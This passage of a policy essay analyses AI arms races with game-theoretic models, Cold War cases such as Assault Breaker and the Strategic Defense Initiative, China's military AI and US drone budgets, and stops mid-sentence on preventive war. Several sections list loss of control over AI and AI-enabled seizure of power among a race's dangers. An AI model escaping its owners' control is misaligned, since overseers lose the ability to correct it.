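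In the model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or a faster one that neglects safety, and one of them is certain to get AGI first. The winner receives *A*, and the other receives *B* from using the technology later. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of winning, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is below 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control over the AI, and war.

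When the rival keeps to the baseline pace, accelerating raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and costs it *c*. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *c* is larger than this gain, the race is a coordination game. Let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 25%, so that accelerating alone gains 0.25 × 8 = 2. A shared danger that costs 1 will not prevent a race, but one that costs 3 might. The same payoffs also show how much trust restraint requires. A country should keep to the baseline pace if the chance that its rival will do the same is above

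(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) ÷ *c*.

This is two-thirds when *c* is 3 and one-third when *c* is 6, so the countries need less trust in each other when the shared danger is worse.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that one accelerating country creates as much danger as two. Once the rival accelerates, both countries lose *c* whether or not the other country joins, so joining the race adds no risk. Abraham and colleagues mention that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one. If joining added a further loss of more than 2 in the example, the second country would do better to let its rival race alone.

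Countries can also reconsider as they go along. In the repeated version of the model, AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability *q*, and the countries earn smaller benefits in the meantime: *C* each if both keep to the baseline pace, *D* each if both accelerate, and *F* for a country that accelerates alone. Each threatens to accelerate permanently if the other does so once. Writing *r* for the gain (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), restraint holds if

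*c* + (*C* − *D*) × *q* ÷ (1 − *q*) > (1 − *q*)*r* + *q*(*F* − *D*).

Suppose *r* = 2 and *c* = 1, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma if played once, and *C* = 1, *D* = 0.5 and *F* = 1.5. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 5.5 and the right side is 1.1, so the threat works. If the chance is 70%, the left side is about 1.2 and the right side is 1.7, and the threat fails because too few rounds are likely to remain in which to punish a cheat.

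The threat also works only if each country notices when the other accelerates. A country that could hide its acceleration for several rounds would collect the higher benefit for longer and might win before the punishment began. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes such a delay in a model of competing AI companies, whose internal systems become visible to others only after a lag. Abraham and colleagues leave most of this problem out. Their model assumes that both countries know all the payoffs and agree about the risks, which is not true of Washington and Beijing.

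Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), is more pessimistic. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other. Root then adds repeated play, the option of striking first, and "wonder weapons" that might follow from an AGI breakthrough, each of which makes the competition worse.

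Root therefore differs from Abraham and colleagues over repetition, which can support restraint in the earlier model. Wonder weapons may partly explain this, since a threat to retaliate later does little to deter a rival who might soon be too strong to punish. But Root also finds that if the dangers of misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to other countries accumulate over time, cooperation to limit that spread may become worthwhile. In both studies, restraint becomes more attractive as the countries' shared danger increases.

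### When knowing more is dangerous

In the coordination game, openness could have prevented the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that openness can also make a race more reckless. In its model, teams have already decided to race to build a powerful AI and choose only how careful to be.

Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* measures the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When *µ* is high, differences in skill affect who wins more than reducing safety does.

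If the teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster, because a more careful leader would tempt the second team to cut corners and overtake. If each team in a two-team race knows only its own skill, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x* ÷ (1 + *e*), also capped at 1, so weaker teams take greater risks.

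For two teams and a *µ* of at least 1 + *e*, the overall chance of disaster is

(1 + *e*)² ÷ 3*µ*²

when each knows only its own skill, and

1 − *µ* ÷ 3*e* + (*µ* − *e*)³ ÷ 3*eµ*²

when each knows both. Armstrong and colleagues give other formulas for lower values of *µ* and for teams that do not even know their own skill. Together they produce these results:

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*µ*) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own skill | Teams know both |
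|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, since a team that knows neither its own skill nor its rival's gains little by gambling. Which of the other two cases is safer depends on enmity and on *µ*, the importance of skill. If the teams know only their own skill, a reckless winner is likely only when both are weak. If they also know each other's skill, a reckless winner is likely whenever the two are similarly skilled, which happens more often when *µ* is high. With less enmity and a low *µ*, it is safer for teams to know each other's skill than to know only their own.

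The most skilful team in these examples never loses through bad luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a quantity *m*, which they call decisiveness. A country whose score is *d* ahead of its rival's wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*md*)).

A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 98% chance if *m* is 20. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning by more.

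Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9, making both countries' abilities public was safer than keeping them private until *m* reached about 6, and more dangerous above that. At this level, one of two equal rivals could raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 65% by cutting its safety by 0.1. Openness helps at lower values of *m* mainly because countries that are far behind find out and stop taking risks, but at higher values the greater danger comes from countries that discover they are evenly matched. Emery-Xu and colleagues match these situations to Cold War episodes, including the missile and space races.

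The distance between rivals also matters in related work. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that when enmity is moderate, or the country behind is not very capable, that country uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

The models give different results on openness partly because they cover different decisions. In the two-country example and in Abraham and colleagues' model, governments decide whether to race, and evidence that a rival is holding back can persuade them to do the same. Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues study how recklessly governments race, and in their models the danger comes from learning that a rival is just behind. A government might therefore do most good by proving that it has stopped a programme without revealing how far the programme had got, though it is hard to verify a halt without exposing that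 progress.

The value of openness may also change as research matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works, and high when they are improving something that exists. Most of DARPA's more speculative projects involve a wide search. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, revealing these projects early is less likely to make a rival reckless than revealing the last steps of a project that everyone expects to succeed. This is only an inference from their model, in which governments cannot choose what to reveal, cannot spy on each other and cannot stay out of the race.

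### How well the models fit military AI

All four models describe a race for one very valuable prize, but AI is a general technology with thousands of uses. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars tended to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, although it could include one in military uses.

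A general technology weakens the reasons to race because the country that comes second can still use it to treat patients or run factories. In the earlier example, raising *B* from 2 to 6 halves the gain from accelerating and lowers the trust required from two-thirds to one-third. But restraint becomes harder to define. No government wants to give up AI in its hospitals, and a rival may mistake commercial investment for military preparation. Companies also race each other. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that in a large enough market, firms will race for AGI even when reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

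Programmes that aim at a particular military surprise fit the models better in one way, because the prize is narrower and the loser gets less of it. They fit worse in another way, because in these models countries hold back only when they risk a shared catastrophe, and most military AI projects do not pose that risk by themselves. A better autopilot for fighter aircraft, for example, is unlikely to cause a disaster that harms both countries equally, so *c* is small and even a modest advantage can justify racing. An AI that might fail dangerously in a nuclear crisis is more likely to be an exception.

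A lead is also worth less if it doesn't last. The American lead over China is already short, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives several reasons why a leader might not get much further ahead. Rivals can steal or distil the leader's AI models, or sabotage its computers. However, in the race models with public information, rivals are most reckless when they are close together. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also describes how a small lead could grow very quickly once AI automates AI research. A government that expects this will consider even a few months' lead well worth having.

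Safety failures should also discourage racing, since an AI that its owner cannot control is of little use. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) also make the race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals might go to war to prevent that, and losing control of it would be a disaster.

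But both governments have to believe this. Suppose accelerating alone gains a government 2, and one government puts the harm from the shared danger at 6 while the other puts it at 1. The second will accelerate whatever the first does, and the first, if it knows this, will accelerate too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials could come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind seemed worse.

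### The case against racing and the best reply

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is against a country's interest, even if it is likely to win. They start with payoffs that supporters of racing might accept, then change them in three steps. The last column of the table below follows from the payoffs.

| Step in the argument | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | When restraint is better |
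|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never |
| A race is more dangerous than supporters admit | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| A decisive lead is doubtful | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never, but equally good if the rival is certain to restrain |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | If the rival is more than one-third likely to restrain |

Accidents are not their only reason for the first change. Even an AI that does exactly what its owner wants could help a small group seize power. Laws and treaties take time, which a race does not allow. A race also makes safety testing less useful, because finding that a system is dangerous helps little if nobody is willing to stop building it.

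Even after the first two changes, a government with any doubt about its rival would still race, so the argument depends on the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to rely on the order of the payoffs rather than the exact numbers, but the numbers matter to a government that is unsure of its rival. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, the order would be the same, but the trust required would double to two-thirds.

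They also argue that racing can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a country that races convinces its rival that restraint is hopeless. In July 2025 they thought the race had not begun, since governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced AI and developers were still releasing many leading models for anyone to download. By May 2026 the Pentagon's research chief and senators were openly discussing how to stay ahead of China, which made the prophecy more plausible but did not prove that China was racing.

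*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds conditions under which a selfish country would choose to pause. The choice depends on the gap between the rivals, the winner's advantage, the harm from an AI that nobody controls, and how certain it is that superintelligence is possible.

Supporters of racing reply that a country that holds back cannot count on its rival to do the same. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay defending Roussel and colleagues' findings, quotes a warning published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the same worry in a formula where a country's security is its own AI capability minus *ψ* times its rival's, and *ψ* is a positive number that measures the rivalry. If *ψ* is 1 and both countries have a capability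 of 10, each has a security of 0. If one pauses while the other advances to 15, the first country's security falls to −5. But the formula leaves out the harm from a disaster, so a unilateral pause looks bad however dangerous the technology is.

The reply does not depend on such a one-sided formula. Even with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, a government that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 25% does better by racing. Without some way to check, it may have no good reason to raise that estimate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, and they admit that a race may be hard to avoid without international cooperation. Their argument is a strong reason to seek an agreement that both sides can verify, but a much weaker reason to stop alone.

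Besides trusting a rival's restraint, a government needs some assurance about what the rival would do if it won, because the loss from coming second depends on the winner's conduct. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leading state that wants to show it would not use a decisive advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. The leader knows its own intentions, but the rival has to judge them from the leader's signals, much as it has to judge a secret programme from its budget.

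In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps makes the unusual argument that faster development could make relations more stable. Kreps thinks much of the danger comes from the long period in which nobody knows who is ahead, which faster development could shorten. Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, warns in the same collection that rapid development leads people to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that knowing a race is close can be worse than not knowing who is ahead, which gives Brundage some support.

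A government that cannot verify anything can still reduce what it would lose by guessing wrong. In the coordination game, a government that restrains while its rival races gets a payoff of 1. Suppose defensive research, such as better protection for military software, raises this payoff to 1.8. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance that the rival will restrain is above about 29%, down from 67%. This is the insurance argument for military research, and here it supports restraint, provided that the rival can tell the defensive work from an attempt to race.

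## How have rivals responded to earlier programmes?

In models of a race, a government reacts to the research it sees or suspects in a rival country. Real reactions are harder to identify, because governments also act on plans of their own. The best evidence concerns the Soviet Union, because historians can compare what its press told the world in the 1980s with what its officers wrote for each other. Evidence about China comes mostly from published documents.

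### Assault Breaker

In the 1970s NATO expected any Soviet attack on West Germany to involve far more tanks than NATO had. Soviet planners meant to send their forces forward in successive waves, or echelons, so that a nuclear strike could not destroy them all at once. The first wave would break through NATO's defences and later ones would move through the gaps. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, and William Perry, who ran the Pentagon's research, wanted to use American electronics to offset the Soviet advantage in numbers. One way was to destroy the later waves while they were still on their way to the front, using only conventional weapons.

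In 1978 DARPA started Assault Breaker to find out whether this was possible. An aircraft with a new radar would spot a column of vehicles far behind the front and pass its position to a ground station. The station would launch a missile that released small bombs above the column, each of which would home in on a vehicle. The aim, according to War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, was to "rip the heart" out of a Soviet attack. In the final test, in New Mexico in 1982, five bombs hit five tanks, but the tanks were stationary and undefended in a desert. The air force and the army then developed the radar and the missile separately. Both were first used in war in 1991, against Iraq, but the missile carried unguided bomblets. The complete system that DARPA had demonstrated never entered service during the Cold War.

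American work on deep-strike weapons did not take the Soviet Union by surprise. The Israeli scholar Dima Adamsky, in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, finds that Soviet military journals picked up the American discussions of deep strikes almost as soon as they began in the mid-1970s. In 1978 Soviet military intelligence warned that NATO might be about to achieve a technological surprise. By the early 1980s the defence ministers of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, considered the new conventional weapons more ominous than the arrival of nuclear weapons had been. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977, believed that they amounted to a revolution in warfare. Adamsky argues that Soviet officers understood the implications better than the Americans and Europeans developing the weapons, who mostly saw a new way to hit the second wave of a Soviet attack.

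Soviet officers also credited the research with more than it had achieved. In November 1985 Major General Vorobyev wrote in the army newspaper that Assault Breaker needed only six to ten minutes to find and destroy a target, and that troops must learn to move out of the way within that time. DARPA's tests of the system had ended three years earlier, and no army owned such a weapon.

*Soviet Responses to FOFA* (1987), from the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, describes how the Soviet army was responding or might respond to Follow-On Forces Attack, NATO's plan for deep strikes, approved in 1984. The army could put more of its strength into the first wave, and some Western observers thought it was already doing so. It could disperse and camouflage the troops behind, as if for nuclear war, though this would slow their advance. It was trying to automate command, because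 a regiment that had three or four days to prepare an attack in the Second World War would now have far less. It also wanted junior officers to improvise more, which would be difficult because Soviet society had always discouraged initiative. Finally, it wanted its own "reconnaissance-strike complexes", the Soviet name for systems that link sensors directly to long-range weapons.

Soviet theorists started writing about a new military revolution around the mid-1970s, before the American plans took shape, and Adamsky thinks it too simple to call their theory a response. News from the West gave them confirmation and examples. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly doubted Soviet officials' claim that their strike complexes were a direct answer to NATO's plan. The Soviet Union never put most of the theory into practice. Ogarkov kept pressing for more investment in advanced technology and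 lost his job in September 1984.

### Did the offset strategy deter or frighten?

Leese (2023) argues that the offset strategy strengthened deterrence because Reagan's open demonstrations of computer-guided weapons put the Soviet advantage in numbers at risk. Leese cites a 1983 conversation between Ogarkov and Leslie Gelb, a former American official. Gelb recalled in 1992 that Ogarkov had despaired of catching up in modern weapons. These depended on computers, and the Soviet Union could not spread computers through its society without an economic revolution, which might require a political one.

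The Office of Technology Assessment describes a more specific way the plan could deter an attack. If NATO could hit trains and roads far behind the front, Soviet commanders would have to bring their forces forward before a war began. Those forces would then arrive safely, but NATO would see them coming. Soviet commanders would have less reason to attack if they had to choose between surprise and strength.

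Both arguments are incomplete because nobody has shown that the new weapons deterred Soviet leaders in the 1980s from an invasion they were considering. Nuclear weapons already gave them a strong reason not to invade. Ogarkov's pessimism, which Gelb reported nine years later, shows that a senior officer thought his side was losing a competition. It would be stronger evidence of deterrence if there were also evidence that the Soviets had abandoned a plan.

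The other reading is that the strategy made the Soviet Union more afraid of a first strike. The Soviet army newspaper accused NATO of seeking superiority through sudden attacks with weapons nearly as destructive as small nuclear ones. A writer in *Moscow News* added in 1984 that nobody could tell a conventional cruise missile from a nuclear one in flight, so the side under attack would have to reply with nuclear weapons and prepare to do so automatically. The Office of Technology Assessment treats much of this as propaganda meant to divide the United States from its European allies and to justify Soviet military spending. New American nuclear missiles, which began to arrive in West Germany in late 1983, also gave Soviet leaders a more immediate reason to fear a first strike.

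Officers' writings on tactics are harder to dismiss. Vorobyev advised commanders to find NATO's new weapons and destroy them before they could fire. Such attacks would have been conventional, but both sides would still have had a dangerous incentive to shoot early. A system like Assault Breaker does the most damage if it fires before the enemy's columns scatter, and it is most exposed before it has fired. In Schelling's terms, the new weapons raised the value of a successful surprise attack.

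However, Adamsky describes changes in the opposite direction. Soviet planners came to think that a war might stay conventional throughout, because conventional weapons could now do many jobs that had once required nuclear ones. In 1983 the General Staff worked out for the first time how to fight such a war, and from 1984 it held very large exercises in strategic defence.

In peacetime, the prospect of deep strikes probably made an invasion less attractive to Soviet planners and pushed their plans a little towards defence. In a crisis, the same prospect would have given generals on both sides a reason to hurry. No such crisis came, so the only evidence for this second effect is what officers planned to do.

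### The Strategic Defense Initiative

President Reagan called for a missile shield in March 1983. The Pentagon spent about $30 billion on research for the resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and closed it in 1993 without deploying anything. Any Soviet response to SDI was therefore a reaction to research and to speeches about it.

Part of the Soviet reaction was imitation. In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved large programmes of its own on missile defence and space weapons. Soviet weapons designers had already wanted to build many of these systems, and an American threat made it easier to get funding. In May 1987 the Soviet Union launched Polyus, an 80-tonne test model of an orbiting laser station, with no working laser. It fell into the Pacific because it was facing the wrong way when it fired its engine.

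Scientists around the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov recommended a much cheaper response, which was to build missiles that could get through a shield. A calculation with invented numbers shows the appeal. Suppose 1,000 warheads face 1,000 interceptors, each of which destroys its target 90% of the time. About 100 warheads get through. If each warhead travels with nine decoys that the defender cannot tell from the real thing, there are 10,000 possible targets, and only about 100 interceptors are aimed at real warheads. They destroy about 90, so about 910 get through. The defender would need 10,000 interceptors to bring that number back down to about 100.

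American officials knew about this problem. In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser on arms control, proposed that the United States deploy a defence only if adding to it cost less than the extra weapons needed to overcome it. SDI never met that condition. Some of the countermeasures continued after both the programme and the Soviet Union had ended. Russia's Avangard, a nuclear-armed hypersonic glider that entered service in 2019, developed from a Soviet project of the late 1980s for getting warheads past American missile defences.

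SDI's effect on arms control changed over time. Soviet negotiators walked out of nuclear talks in late 1983 over the new missiles in Europe. They returned in 1985 to talks that also covered space weapons, and supporters of SDI say worry about it brought them back. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons. They failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused. Four months later Gorbachev dropped limits on SDI as a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, which the two men signed in December 1987.

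The Soviet Union made concessions after its scientists had argued that a shield would be easy to defeat, so fear of the shield does not easily explain them. Podvig (2013) sought to explain the change with documents that had recently become available, many of them from a senior adviser in the Communist Party's defence industry department. He found that Soviet officials, like American ones, never agreed on what SDI was or how much it mattered.

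Historians also dispute whether SDI strained the Soviet economy. Margaret Thatcher said Reagan's decision to pursue it was central to winning the Cold War. Alexander Bessmertnykh, a former Soviet foreign minister, said at a 1993 conference that SDI had sped up the Soviet Union's decline. Podvig writes that most indicators pointed to failure, and that SDI "never got off the ground" as a way to put stress on the Soviet economy. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reached a similar conclusion in 1994, citing revised CIA estimates that Soviet military spending stayed roughly constant through the 1980s, with no jump after Reagan's speech.

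The spending figures are better evidence than the recollections of people with reputations to protect, although the CIA's estimates were uncertain and a constant total can hide money moving between projects. Even if SDI cost the Soviet Union little, it may have convinced some Soviet leaders of what Ogarkov already believed, that they could not compete in electronics without reform. SDI would then have succeeded in a sense, but only because Gorbachev came to power and chose reform, and a more frightened leader could have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same research.

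SDI also prompted a response from China, although it was not aimed at China. In March 1986 four senior Chinese scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping that the United States and Europe were spending huge sums on advanced technology, citing SDI as a main example, and that China would fall behind if it did nothing. Deng approved what became the 863 Programme, named after the year and month of the letter. For the next three decades it funded Chinese research on space, lasers, automation and computing, including intelligent computers.

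### China, the Third Offset and AlphaGo

The 863 Programme shows that China's interest in these technologies is older than the present competition. The Gulf War strengthened that interest in 1991, when Chinese officers watched precision weapons, guided partly by Assault Breaker's radar, defeat an army equipped much like their own. In 1993 the Chinese military rewrote its basic guidance to prepare for wars "under high-technology conditions".

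In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, the Secretary of Defense, announced the search for a Third Offset Strategy. Nuclear weapons had been the first offset and precision weapons the second. Robert Work, Hagel's deputy, wanted to build it around AI and autonomy, with machines that would help people decide faster and uncrewed systems that would fight beside crewed ones. The Pentagon planned to spend about $18 billion on it over five years. Work meant to publicise part of the effort in order to deter China and Russia, and to keep the rest secret for use in a war.

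Elsa Kania, an American analyst who reads Chinese military writing, found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that Chinese strategists had followed the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy closely and feared that it would widen the gap between the American and Chinese armed forces. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 led to high-level seminars in the Chinese military, and some officers took it as proof that a machine could outdo people at the kind of analysis and strategy that commanders need in war. The match was a commercial demonstration by DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, and hundreds of millions of people watched it. It apparently did more to convince Chinese officers than the Third Offset, which was designed partly to impress them.

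China's national AI plan followed soon after, in July 2017, and that October Xi Jinping called for faster development of "intelligentized" military capabilities at the party congress. The plan is partly a reaction to other countries, since it describes AI as a new focus of international competition and notes that other developed countries already have strategies for it. But most of it concerns the economy. It sets a target for China's core AI industry of one trillion yuan (about $150 billion) a year by 2030, and civil-military cooperation is only one of its main tasks. China's 2019 defence white paper is clearer evidence of a military reaction, since it accuses the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority" through new technology.

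It matters how much of this is reaction, because only that part would shrink if the United States held back. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, who studied arms races after the First World War, separated the two influences in an equation. If *x* is China's effort and *U* is America's, the rate at which China's effort grows is

*kU* − *ax* + *g*,

where *k* is the strength of the reaction, *a* reflects how much the burden of existing spending discourages more, and *g* stands for China's own aims. China's effort settles where growth stops, at (*kU* + *g*) ÷ *a*. Let *U* be 50 and *a* be 0.5. If *k* is 0.2 and *g* is 10, China's effort settles at 40, and halving the American effort would lower it to 30. If *k* is 0.05 and *g* is 17.5, it also settles at 40, but halving the American effort would lower it only to 37.5. An outsider who sees only the 40 cannot tell which is true.

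China wanted advanced computing long before 2014, which suggests a large *g*. The rush of military interest in 2016 and 2017 looks like a reaction, though partly to a company. A fair guess is that China would be building military AI today even without the Third Offset, though it might have started a few years later and with different priorities. Kania also saw the Chinese military moving from copying American ideas towards developing its own, so reaction probably now explains less of China's effort.

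Recent evidence shows that the Chinese military has adopted AI widely but gives little indication of the technology's quality. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined more than 2,800 notices of AI-related contracts that the military awarded in 2023 and 2024, and found many private companies among the winners. In September 2025 China paraded uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones through Beijing. The following month Reuters reported that the military was seeking DeepSeek's models in its tenders, and that the state arms company Norinco had shown a vehicle that used them to drive itself at 50 km/h.

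Chinese experts sound less confident among themselves. In 2024 Sam Bresnick, also of the Georgetown centre, reviewed 59 of their articles in Chinese defence journals. Many of the experts complained about poor data, weak networks and AI that commanders could not trust, and many thought the United States was ahead. Such worries can slow a military down or help it argue for more money.

### The Atlantic Council's wargames

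Historical cases cannot be rerun, so researchers sometimes ask experts to act out a rivalry. *Competitive Strategy Insights from Wargames* (Jensen, Watts and colleagues, 2020) describes two such games that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, ran for the US Army in July 2019. The players chose how to invest rather than fighting battles, with one turn covering 2025–2030 and another covering 2030–2035.

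Three American teams in one game and four in the other each designed a plan to modernise the army, while one team for China and one for Russia each planned for the whole country. Players marked their choices on a board and explained how each would give them an advantage. No team could shift more than 10% of its research budget, because real bureaucracies rarely allow more. Experts then commented on the moves, and the teams adjusted them.

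The American teams spent mainly on technology, including AI, networks and long-range missiles. The teams playing China and Russia did some of the same, and the China team in one game set out to "intelligentize" its forces in the second turn. But much of their response was to work around the American weapons by funding proxy forces, cyber operations, propaganda and foreign infrastructure. They hoped to draw the United States into small conflicts in which it would fire million-dollar missiles at irregular fighters. Jensen, Watts and colleagues compare this to the stability-instability paradox, the Cold War idea that rivals who dare not fight a large war may feel freer to start small ones. If the players were right, research that successfully deters a large war could shift the competition to areas where DARPA's programmes are not designed to help.

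The players for Russia also feared that the army's new long-range missiles could reach their nuclear forces, so they planned to attack those missiles early in a crisis. Vorobyev had given much the same advice about Assault Breaker more than thirty years earlier. The players may have known that history, so their plan hardly counts as independent confirmation.

Deception came up repeatedly. In the second game, the Russia team presented a false plan in the first turn that put 75% of its money into bombers, missiles and air defences. At least two American teams took those investments into account. The Russia team was actually spending on cheap methods such as disinformation and defences against drones. It was pleased to see the Americans choose costly and perhaps unattainable technology, which it compared to SDI ("Star Wars"). One American team also planned a deception, in which it would fund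 quantum computing and a publicity campaign to make rivals spend on it too. In both games, teams felt threatened by different things from those their opponents had intended.

The games were small and experimental. Their budget figures were rough, and the teams never had to test their plans against each other in combat, which may be why nearly everyone finished content. The players in the second game were students on a course for military planners. Most importantly, the games tested open investment in army modernisation. Teams described their plans to each other, so apart from the Russian deception, nobody had to guess what a rival was hiding. A planner can use the games to identify kinds of response they might otherwise overlook, but not to estimate how often real governments would choose them.

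### Is there an AI arms race?

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who has written widely on autonomous weapons, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI is not an arms race. Scholars use that term for rivals that increase their forces or military spending unusually fast because of each other. Most uses of AI are civilian, and Scharre judged military spending on it far too small to qualify, at under 1% of the American defence budget. He still thought the competition was risky, because a security dilemma can arise even without large budgets. Countries might cut corners on testing, or speed up their forces until people could no longer control them, because each feared that the other would do so first.

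In 2026 the Trump administration asked for about 240 times as much money for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a proposal closer to what Scharre had said was missing. The group took over Replicator, a plan announced in 2023 to field large numbers of cheap drones to counter China. Defense One (2026) reports that Replicator was "limping along" by 2025, with no permanent home or steady funding.

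Congress looks unlikely to provide most of the money. Only $1 billion of the request was in the ordinary defence budget (Breaking Defense, *'Truly concerns me'*, 2026). The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill without the usual 60 votes. In November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Senator Chris Coons, a senior Democrat, thought Congress was out of time to pass one (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

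| Stage | Money for the group |
|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2026 | $226 million |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $54.6 billion |
| House committee's bill for 2027 | $1 billion |
| Senate committee's bill for 2027 | $3 billion in additional funds |

By early December 2026 neither bill was law. The House Appropriations Committee would provide the amount in the ordinary request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* would add $3 billion but spread it across the armed services. Even if that came on top of the first $1 billion, the total would be about 7% of the request and less than 0.4% of the Senate's $1.07 trillion defence bill, though nearly 18 times what the group had in 2026. Whether this looks like an arms race depends on whether one measures the growth of a single budget or its share of the whole defence budget. Scharre's argument relies mainly on the share, and by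 that measure it still holds.

In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the senators who rejected the administration's approach object to paying for lasting needs with one-time money. They point out that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress approved them. They do not argue that a huge drone budget might alarm China.

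An arms race also needs two sides that react to each other, but the reasons officials give for this spending are largely unrelated to a rival's programmes. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who runs the group, spoke in September about Ukraine and the Middle East, where an enemy could use a $100,000 drone to attack a $2 billion ship. Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, also cited Ukraine when he announced the command that month. A memo described in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines* (2026) sets a target of October 2027 for the command to begin work, although creating it requires legislation. China's official defence budget grew by about 7% a year from 2022 to 2025, a steady rise that gives no sign of a sudden response, but the budget includes no published figure for AI.

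"Arms race" is therefore still a poor description of military AI as a whole. It may become a better one for drones, because both countries are buying them in large numbers and each can count some of what the other builds. Marks says that all of his group's systems are classified, so Chinese planners have to judge them by the budget, and the first figure they saw was $54.6 billion. Soviet officers drilled against a weapon that DARPA had only tested, and Soviet designers won funding to counter a shield that was never built. Chinese officers who want larger budgets can likewise cite the American request, regardless of what Congress funds.

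## Could fear of a breakthrough lead to a preventive attack?

Soviet officers responded to American research by changing their tactics, and Soviet designers copied some of it and planned countermeasures. A government that fears a rival's research could respond more dangerously, by attacking before the research succeeds. A state launches such a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later. It need not believe that the rival is about to attack or even has hostile plans.

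### The commitment problem

Wars destroy lives and wealth, so two governments can usually both do better by settling than by fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon proposed reasons why they sometimes fail to agree. One is that governments hide or exaggerate their strength. Another, the commitment problem, can cause a war even when neither side has secrets.

Suppose two states share a disputed region equally, and one of them will soon be much stronger. To avoid a war while it is still weak, the rising state promises to respect the present border forever. The promise may be sincere, but once the state is stronger it will be able to demand more, and no court or police force can hold it to its word. The other state can foresee this, and may prefer a war today on fairly even terms to a bad settlement later. The rising state can offer concessions now, but these may be too small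 to make up for what the other expects to lose.

Some invented numbers show when fear of a research programme would lead to war. A state holds half of what is in dispute, or 0.5. A war now would end its rival's programme and leave the state with 0.4 after costs. If the state waits and the programme succeeds, the rival will take more and leave it with 0.2. If the programme fails, the state keeps its 0.5. Let *q* be the state's estimate of the chance of success. Waiting is then worth

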